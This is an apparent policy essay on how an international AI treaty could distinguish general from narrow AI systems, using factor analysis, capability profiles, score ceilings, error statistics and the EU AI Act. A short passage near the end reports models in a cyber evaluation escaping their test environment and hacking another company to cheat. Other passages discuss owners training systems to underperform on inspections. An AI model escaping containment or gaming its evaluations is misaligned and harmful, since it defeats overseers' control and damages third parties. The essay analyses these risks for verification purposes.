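Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. His work led to factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden factors that would explain such correlations. If a single factor explains most of the variation, psychologists call it *g*, for general ability. Researchers have run similar analyses on language models' test scores, and inspectors could in principle treat a high score on the common factor as the sign of a general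 system.

The factor is a property of the group, not of any individual member. In the 2021 paper, 496 people attempted a set of maze puzzles, and no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation, although some individuals were very general by the paper's metric. Conversely, a group with a strong common factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

This is worse for AI systems because developers can copy them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that adding a specialist to the pool several times can change the results so much that the other systems look like outliers. Across the three invented systems, scores in the specialist's domain correlate at 0.42 with scores in a second domain that the generalist has also mastered. Adding eight more copies of the specialist reduces the correlation to exactly zero, and further copies make it negative. The evidence for a common factor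 between those domains is then gone, though the generalist is just as general as before.

A government could skew the reference pool without breaking any rule by encouraging its companies to release dozens of near-identical specialist models before the pool closes. Even without manipulation, the pool is hard to keep stable. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that two factor analyses of language models only a few months apart found different factors. The method also needs far more systems than tests. By the rule of thumb in the 2021 paper, ten tests would require at least 100 systems, more frontier models than inspectors are likely to have.

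A common factor in capability test results may add little to a compute threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which many of the models' capabilities rose closely in line with training compute. To that extent, auditors who measured the factor would learn what they could have learned more cheaply by counting FLOP.

### Counting what users can ask for

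A much simpler test is to count the tasks a system will do. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. As a rough guide, they suggest the list of functions in its application programming interface (API), the commands other software can use to access it. An inspector could read this list in an afternoon and would learn few trade secrets from it.

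The task count depends on how one describes a task, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. A language model that translates messages on a social network could be doing "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text). The narrower the description, the less general the system appears. Weighting each use by the money it earns would avoid some of these disputes, but they observe that Aladdin, the investment firm BlackRock's trading system, would then oddly count as more general than a language model.

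Counting the domains in which a system accepts requests gives 1 for the invented specialist and 10 for the invented weak system, however poor its answers. The near-complete generalist gets 9 or 10, depending on whether it accepts requests that it always fails. But if each system has only one command, "answer this", all three get 1. By this definition, a trillion-parameter language model that users reach through a single function is specialised.

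That suits the paper's purpose of making software easier for its users to specify and audit, but it works badly for a treaty. A state could put a general assistant behind an interface with one button marked "design a protein" while its own engineers kept using the full model. The interface would restrict outside customers, but a rival state would be worried about the engineers' access.

### Graded levels

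Some researchers avoid formulas and sort systems into levels. The best-known scheme is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks. The scheme separates narrow systems from general ones and grades each by performance. "Competent" means matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

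In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and divide it into six levels.

| Level | Breadth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
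| G.4 | Most human mental tasks | |
| G.5 | All human mental tasks | |

Diplomats could understand this table without a statistician's help, and it places its examples where most people would. The specialist among the invented systems would be at G.1 or G.2 and the near-complete generalist at G.4. The weak system could be almost anywhere, because Morris and colleagues define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The weak system reaches difficulty 1 in all ten domains but difficulty 2 in none.

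Negotiators would also have to agree on what makes tasks "closely related". If a model handles molecular biology, chemistry, laboratory software and clinical advice, its owner could call these one domain, biomedicine, and claim G.2, while a rival could count four domains and claim G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned levels to their four examples by describing what each system does, without running tests, so their paper offers no procedure for settling such a dispute. G.3 is also so wide that it includes both the ChatGPT of 2022 and a much stronger model that could operate a computer.

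### Scores against human abilities

In a more detailed approach, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides ability into broad and narrow skills and which most modern intelligence tests follow. Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10% to a total score, and 100% means AGI.

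| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
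| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are well behind the GPT-6 family, but the table shows how the method scores a system with uneven abilities. GPT-5 scored little more than half marks, largely because it could not form lasting memories and handled images and sound poorly. Yet it was general by any ordinary standard, since it could write software, explain law and solve mathematics problems.

*A Definition of AGI* sets a high bar for calling a system fully general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing AGI definitions, notes that the models tested fail this definition because it demands parity across the whole capability profile. That result is sensible for people who want to avoid announcing AGI too early. Treaty inspectors, however, must avoid calling a system narrow too early, and "not yet AGI" would be a very lenient standard for them to use.

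The invented systems show how scores depend on the marking rules. This example treats their ten domains as the ten abilities and assumes that a well-educated adult reaches difficulty 5. If a system earns marks only by reaching that level, the specialist scores 10%, the near-complete generalist 90% and the weak system 0%. If partial credit is proportional, the weak system scores 20%, more than the specialist.

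The choice of weights matters as much, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their equal weights are one of many possible choices. If negotiators raised the weight of long-term memory storage from 10% to 50% and reduced the others evenly, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 32%. A state could defend the change by quoting the paper's statement that memory is perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

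The overall score also depends on how the ten scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) assumes that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares models under different exponents for averaging their abilities. With some exponents, a weak ability lowers the overall score much more than it would under simple addition. The geometric mean, an extreme case, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The near-complete generalist then drops from 90% to 0%, level with the specialist, and GPT-5 also drops to 0%. If a treaty used this measure, a developer could remove one ability, such as hearing, and present the rest as a narrow system.

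Hendrycks and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the total and recommend publishing the whole profile. Even that leaves a good deal to argue about:

- The tasks are specifications that anyone can mark by hand, and different graders may reach different scores.
- The sample questions are in English and, as the paper concedes, are not culturally neutral.
- Speed is worth a tenth of the total, so a developer could lower the score by running the model on slower machines.
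- According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition does not say whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. Two testers could follow it faithfully and elicit different amounts of ability.

The ten abilities may not include what a narrow system does best. RFdiffusion would score 0% because none of them involves designing proteins. This score correctly reflects its narrowness but does not indicate how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues treat "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" as separate categories that could arrive before AGI.

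Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, replace the single score with percentiles for ten mental faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. The researchers also want private questions, outside auditors, and tests of the whole system including its built-in tools. These precautions would suit a treaty too, but its parties could bargain over the human sample. A better-educated sample would lower the AI system's percentiles, so a government with a general system to protect could ask for university graduates in the name of rigour. The framework is also unfinished, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition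 (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) are still scarce.

### Separate scales for separate demands

The scheme by Zhou and colleagues handles the invented systems best. Like the 2021 metric, it takes difficulty into account, but it doesn't pool everything into one curve. It has rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Eleven concern mental abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five concern branches of knowledge, and the last two record how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 and above. A question about who holds a false belief may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

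GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 existing tasks. The rated questions form a test battery called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. To find a model's ability on one scale, testers take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success against the demand level, and read off the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales produces an ability profile.

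If the ten invented domains were ten such scales, the specialist would score 10 on one and 0 on the other nine. The near-complete generalist would score 10 on nine and 0 on one, and the weak system would score 1 on all ten. Testers could then tell all three apart, and could also tell the specialist from the system that solves a random tenth of everything.

The method also resists some manipulations that distort simpler scores. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. Adding copies of other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's profile, which depends only on its own answers.

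An inspector would most like to know how a system will do on tasks outside the test, and there is some evidence that this can be predicted. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the demand levels of each question and checked how well it separated the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictor averaged 0.84 on questions like those it had seen, 0.81 on tasks held back from training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks held back. Predictions this accurate are useful for planning further tests, but too uncertain to certify that a system cannot do something. All 15 models in the study were general language models, so it did not test whether the profiles can detect a general model trained to look narrow.

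ADeLe's present scales do not match the lines a treaty would draw. One scale, knowledge of applied sciences, covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most engineering. A model that answered every medical question but no legal ones would get a middling result, and so might a model that was mediocre in all these fields. ADeLe also uses only text, so it could not test RFdiffusion. Negotiators would have to add finer scales for the fields they meant to exempt, and each new scale would give someone a chance to set a boundary in their own favour.

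The treaty's parties would also have to choose the questions. The first version of ADeLe has few demanding items on spatial reasoning, and only about 300 questions informed its results on modelling other minds. A system with unsuspected abilities in those areas would look narrower than it is. The labels could be manipulated too. If hard questions carry low demand labels, a model that fails them appears to fail at easy work, and its measured ability drops. An American company's model did all the labelling in the study, which a Chinese delegation would probably not accept.

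That last problem can be partly solved because the rubrics are public and written in ordinary language. Five people applied them to a sample of questions, and their consensus labels had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. Each state could label the proposed questions with its own model, and the states could then compare results and send only the disputed questions to a joint panel.

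## Turning test scores into a legal limit

Before test scores can determine whether a system is permitted, negotiators must decide which scores a permitted system may have. Suppose they agree on thirteen domains, including protein design, law, mathematics and hacking, and write 100 questions for each. The owners of RFdiffusion and of a general assistant that runs on GPT-6.2 both declare protein design as their system's field. The table applies three possible rules to the two systems. No draft treaty contains these rules, and the figures are only examples.

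| Rule | What a permitted system may score | RFdiffusion | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ceilings | At most 20% in every domain except the declared one | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Domain count | 50% or more in at most three domains | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Danger ceilings | Below a set level on each listed dangerous capability, with no other limits | Depends on the list | Prohibited |

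RFdiffusion easily passes the outside ceilings and the domain count because it cannot answer questions about law or mathematics. Its status under danger ceilings depends on whether the list includes protein design. The assistant fails all three rules because it would score far above 20% in mathematics and above 50% in most domains, and its hacking ability alone would put it over any plausible danger ceiling.

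Ceilings on scores outside the declared domains test the owner's claim, but useful narrow systems often need supporting skills. A program that advises doctors has to read, write, do arithmetic and know some chemistry, so it might exceed 20% in four or five domains that its owner never declared. The owner could declare those as well, but a long enough declaration would exempt a general system. Negotiators would therefore need a fixed list of permitted fields, with the supporting skills each one requires. They would also have to account for question format, because a program that guesses at random scores about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, which breaks a 20% ceiling.

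The domain count allows for supporting skills and does not depend on anyone's declaration. Its weakness is that a system scoring 49% in all thirteen domains passes because it is below the level in each, although slightly better elicitation could raise it to the level in all of them at once. The count also does not restrict which domains a system may be good at, so hacking could be one of its three.

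The two rules can disagree about a model like GPT-4b micro, the protein model that OpenAI made from a general assistant. If it had kept enough of its earlier training to score 40% in law and 30% in programming, outside ceilings would prohibit it, but the domain count would permit it.

Danger ceilings require the fewest tests, reveal the least about a model's other uses and avoid the question of whether a system is general. They would permit any general system that lacked the listed abilities, or whose testers failed to bring them out. They would also prohibit some narrow systems. A treaty could combine them with outside ceilings, so that a narrow but expert virology system would also face a limit in its own field.

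### What tests of danger measure

An ordinary benchmark score is the share of tasks that a system completed. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much closer the system brings someone to causing a specific harmful outcome. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers specify the outcome, who is attempting it, what that person or group already has, and which obstacle the model removes. Testers can then compare what people achieve with and without the model.

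A test's result depends on which outcome it measures. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people could complete the work. Models of similar ability could therefore exceed a limit based on written protocols but stay under one based on finished laboratory work.

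Comparing how people perform with and without a model is awkward for a treaty between states, because a state laboratory already has most of what a novice lacks. A treaty could instead define a level of ability that counts as dangerous no matter who uses the model. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model can reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to invent a new kind of cyberattack and carry it out from start to finish against a heavily defended target, given only a broad goal.

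The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave three OpenAI models a test that bears directly on the first of these definitions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes an attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into and move through by itself. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network with a planted route of 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

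Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
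|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure ability, not what a member of the public could get the models to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the other conditions. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for or responding to intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no login credentials, they in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. They had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search.

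The test is therefore strong evidence that both Astra models can devise and carry out an attack on a hardened network once they have a foothold, but it provides no evidence about whether they could escape detection. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating and described them as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative because, as AISI acknowledged, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

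### Whether danger tests also reveal generality

If only general systems could pass a test like Zero Energy, danger ceilings could largely replace a generality test at a fraction of the cost. Some evidence supports this premise. AISI sees attack ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). The Astra models' behavior on Zero Energy fits that view. Over many hours, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, using skills that are useful well beyond hacking.

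But specialised programs can hack too. At the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help, though none of them could have answered a question about law. In a more recent case described by CSIS, researchers used specially trained genome models, which process genetic sequences much as language models process text, to design viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. Those viruses do not infect people, and the work took experts and a well-equipped laboratory, but it shows how much a narrow model can do in a sensitive field.

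A low score on a danger test is also poor evidence that a system is narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it set records on SecureBio's biology tests and could write software. It would have counted as narrow under a treaty that used Zero Energy as its only marker.

Doing well at a specialist task doesn't show that a system is narrow either. In a second round of laboratory work in OpenAI's November protein study, GPT-6 models redesigned the parts of antibodies that attach to a target. 凤凰网 reported that 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70%) for six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, bound their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibody drugs, 179 (66%) still bound. An owner could present such results as proof that a general assistant is a protein tool.

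For language models, a high score on a long hacking test is good evidence of breadth, because nobody has shown a narrow language model that can score as high. For other kinds of programs, a high score is evidence only of danger. Inspectors would still need ceilings on measures other than danger tests to find general systems that score low on those tests.

### Errors near the limit

A score from a sample of questions is an estimate. If a system would correctly answer a share *p* of all possible questions in a domain, and testers draw *n* of them at random, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true score of 20% and a test of 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a score between 12% and 28%.

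If a treaty permits scores up to 20% and testers flag every result above that, they will flag a permitted system whose true score is exactly 20% nearly half the time. To reduce these false alarms to 5%, they would have to flag only results above about 26.6%, but a prohibited system with a true score of 25% would then pass almost two tests in three.

Official testers already report this kind of uncertainty. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave 95% confidence intervals for exploit-writing scores in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. A treaty would have to specify how such an interval affects the verdict. If the owner must show that the whole interval is below 20%, the system has to score about 13% or less on 100 questions. If the inspectors must show that the whole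 interval is above 20%, it has to score about 29% or more. For scores in between, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

False alarms also accumulate across domains. If a permitted system is at the limit in all twelve domains, and each test has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, its chance of passing all twelve is 0.95¹² = 0.54. Testers would wrongly flag 46% of such systems, or fewer if errors tend to occur together. RFdiffusion, which scores zero outside its field, would not face this risk, but borderline systems would, such as a medical assistant with many supporting skills.

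Testers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the score at which they flag a system, repeating a failed test, or asking more questions. The next table compares these options using the normal approximation. The last column assumes a prohibited system whose true score is 30% in one domain.

| Procedure | Score that triggers a flag | False alarms across twelve domains | Chance of catching the 30% system in that domain |
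|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions per domain, 5% error per ceiling | Above 26.6% | 46% | 77% |
| 100 questions, error per ceiling cut to 0.43% | Above 30.5% | 5% | 45% |
| 100 questions, then 100 new ones if flagged | Above 26.6% both times | 3% | 60% |
| 400 questions, error per ceiling cut to 0.43% | Above 25.3% | 5% | 98% |

Only the extra questions reduce both kinds of error at a useful rate, but twelve domains with 400 questions each require 4,800 questions, and halving the standard error again would require four times as many. The calculation assumes the questions are independent. Ten questions about one contract are closer to one independent question than to ten, so a test with many such groups is less precise than its length suggests.

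Long tests such as Zero Energy have a different problem, since they produce only a dozen or so results. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. That hardly matters for a ceiling, because a system with a 78% success rate would still be over it. The small number of runs matters more when a system fails. If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

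Negotiators must also choose whether to base the limit on a model's average success rate or on whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The average better reflects routine use, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports both kinds of figure. The model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and averaged 59% on a set of longer attack scenarios.

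### How limits age

Whether a model exceeds a ceiling depends on which questions the test includes. Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra a set of attacks on real software and hardware, sorted into four levels of difficulty. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. A treaty with a 50% ceiling would prohibit the model if its annex named the easy challenges, and permit it if the annex named any other set. The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the assigned levels did not fully match how difficult the challenges were for the model.

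Hard questions also make poor ceilings because AI models can master them quickly. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

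A 20% ceiling on Tier 4 would have cleared every model in the world in July 2025, including general assistants that could already solve school and university problems. Fourteen months later, the same ceiling would have prohibited the leading ones, although they were general at both dates. A ceiling on ordinary mathematics would have flagged them from the start. Ceilings on abilities outside a system's specialty should therefore use moderately difficult questions, which a competent generalist can answer and a true specialist cannot. Such a test can stay useful after the best models have mastered it, because inspectors don't need to rank them.

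Danger ceilings have to be set near the frontier, so they go out of date faster. AISI measures cyber ability partly by a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If negotiations and ratification took two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

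A benchmark can also become less reliable even if models' abilities don't change. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In a treaty, problems seen in training would raise scores and cause false alarms, while faulty marking would lower scores and cause misses. A government could cite whichever fault helped it dispute an unwelcome result.

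New questions can show how much a model's score depends on familiarity with the test. On the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. But Astra scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to OpenAI. A treaty with a 50% ceiling would therefore prohibit Astra if it used the original test but permit it if it used the rebuilt one. Astra may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

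If a treaty renewed its test questions regularly, a change in scores could come from the models or from the difficulty of the new questions. To tell which, the parties could keep an unchanging reference model and test it on every new set. If its score fell from 60% to 40%, the new set would be harder, and the parties could lower the ceiling to match. They could also define the ceiling relative to the reference model, for example as half its score on the same questions. Both sides would have to be able to run the reference model, and its training would have to predate all the questions. Otherwise its familiarity with the old questions would make the new ones look harder than they were.

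Developers normally have a reason to train on leaked test questions, because high scores attract customers. Under a ceiling, high scores outside the declared field would count against them, so a dishonest owner could instead use a leak to learn which questions the system should get wrong. An honest owner could be harmed if questions entered the training data by accident and raised the system's scores. Using a new, secret set of questions for each inspection guards against both problems. Each state could write half the questions, seal them, and publish them after the test so that the other side could check the marking.

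Keeping questions secret is harder when the system under test can hack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. CSIS recounts that the models reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Treaty testers would have to keep the answers on machines with no connection to the model.

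### The European Union's working definition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already makes a legal distinction between general-purpose AI models and other models. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how developers sell or release the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or what score counts as competent.

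In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. The Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its developers used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It chose the compute figure because that amount is typical for models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) trained on a large amount of data. It included language generation because a model that can use language can usually perform many different tasks.

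This test combines the amount of computation, which is easy to count, with a visible feature of the output, and it needs no evaluation profile. It sorts the two main examples correctly. RFdiffusion generates protein shapes, so the presumption doesn't cover it, however much computation went into it. The presumption does cover GPT-6.2, which generates language. GPT-4b micro is again uncertain, because its training data mixed protein sequences with biological text. An inspector would have to check whether it can still write ordinary sentences.

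The guidelines treat the two conditions as an indication that a model is general-purpose and allow exceptions both ways. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions, since it produces text from a large training run, but the Commission does not class it as general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. A model that does not meet both conditions can still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality. Difficult cases therefore still depend on the Act's vague wording.

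A higher tier of the Act comes closer to using test results. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier after considering criteria that include benchmark results, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, and its ability to learn new ones. The Act doesn't set scores for these criteria.

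Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They include writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data and, for the higher tier, assessing risks and taking security measures. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Separate provisions cover people who modify someone else's model.

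The EU can tolerate a vague definition because it has a regulator to apply it and a court to correct the regulator. Mistakes also have fairly minor consequences, since a developer wrongly classed as general-purpose has to write documents but doesn't have to delete its model. Rival states would have no common court, and a misclassification could close a laboratory or leave a prohibited system running. The EU's exclusion for research models would be a serious gap in a treaty, because a rival government would most want to inspect systems like the unreleased OpenAI model that beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench.

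### Precise limits and the companies that work around them

In a LessWrong post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) criticised proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court could apply that definition with certainty only after the extinction. Hernandez wants the law to prohibit precursors instead, meaning specific abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. Liability would not depend on intent or fault.

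Hernandez argues that these limits must be precise because company lawyers look for gaps. The post compares this to multinationals that follow the wording of tax law but pay far less than it intended. By Hernandez's rough estimate, they get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent. Society can absorb that much avoidance in tax, but not in a ban on extinction-level technology. If AI safety specialists leave the definition to policymakers, Hernandez expects policymakers to choose whatever is easiest to measure, probably compute, and companies to optimise against it.

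The model for a precise limit is nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. These figures are less like prohibitions than the post suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to decide how much missing material its inspectors must be able to detect, and states may lawfully own far more under inspection. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. In each case, crossing the number leads to closer scrutiny. A test score above the ceiling could likewise trigger a longer test on new questions instead of an immediate ban. The error rates for single tests of 100 questions are a strong reason to prefer this approach.

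Precursor limits also assume that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) disputes this. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor before the next scheduled test, or the two may appear together if the same improvement produces both. Results from the Zero Energy range offer some support for this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, little more than two months after Sol's first limited release. An inspector who watched only that range would have had no warning. Other tests did give some warning, since Sol had already scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and OpenAI had rated it "High", the level below Critical.

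Several replies to Hernandez's post questioned whether precision prevents evasion at all. Harold, a lawyer in Tokyo, wrote that officials at Japan's national tax authority keep some lines ambiguous and penalise companies that follow the text of the law but violate its spirit. The officials also publish answers to companies' questions, but do not consider themselves bound by an answer that someone exploits in bad faith. A company that does not know exactly where a line is has a reason to stay well away from it. Harold conceded that this method could invite corruption and instability, and credited the officials' professionalism with preventing both. Hernandez replied that companies might move their most dangerous projects abroad.

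Harold's argument is persuasive for a trusted authority that governs its own territory. Under a treaty, however, the official who interprets the spirit of the rule might come from a rival state, and the inspected government would suspect that any ambiguous verdict was political. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in much this way over Brezhnev's assurances about the Backfire bomber. Precise limits at least let both sides calculate the result, but a system's owner can calculate it too, and can train the system to score 19% where the ceiling is 20%. Keeping the questions secret and setting the ceiling well below the level that worries the parties would make this less useful.

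A precise limit also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Another commenter pointed to the former US ban on assault weapons, which named specific models and features and capped magazines at ten rounds. The commenter argued that many of the features were cosmetic and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. An AI treaty would repeat the mistake if it capped scores on a famous benchmark that had little to do with how broad or dangerous a system's capabilities were.

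A third commenter suggested reversing the definition, so that every system would count as AGI unless it was a "Verifiably Incapable System", such as one trained only on a narrow and safe dataset like protein structures. Critics replied that a comparable definition of a nuclear weapon would include a glass of tap water, since water contains traces of a fusion fuel. The objection is fair for a rule that covers all software, but weaker for one that covers only systems above a certain amount of training, because there are few of them and their owners can afford to prove them incapable. RFdiffusion would be exempt because of its training data, whatever questions the testers chose. GPT-4b micro began as a general assistant, so its training data would not exempt it, and its owner would have to show by other means that the general ability was gone.

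## How test conditions change the measured capability

The owner of GPT-4b micro would probably offer low scores in law, programming and hacking as proof that the model had lost its general ability. Even if the owner is honest, the questions are fair and the model performs as well as it can, these scores could mislead inspectors, because a score depends on the test conditions as well as on the model. Those conditions include how many tokens the model may use on each task, how many attempts it gets, and whether it gets feedback when an answer is wrong.

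A legitimate high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only how it performed under one set of conditions, just as a cruise missile's short test flight doesn't show its maximum range. To conclude that the ability is absent, inspectors have to believe that the model would also fail under the other conditions its owner could arrange. Testers can therefore show that a system is general with a few successes, but to certify it as narrow, they have to conclude that it lacks ability in every domain outside the declared one.

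### Larger token budgets

Testers cap the tokens for each task to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap used to make little difference in hacking tests, because models lost track of their work or got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with Irregular, found that models from November 2025 onwards made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

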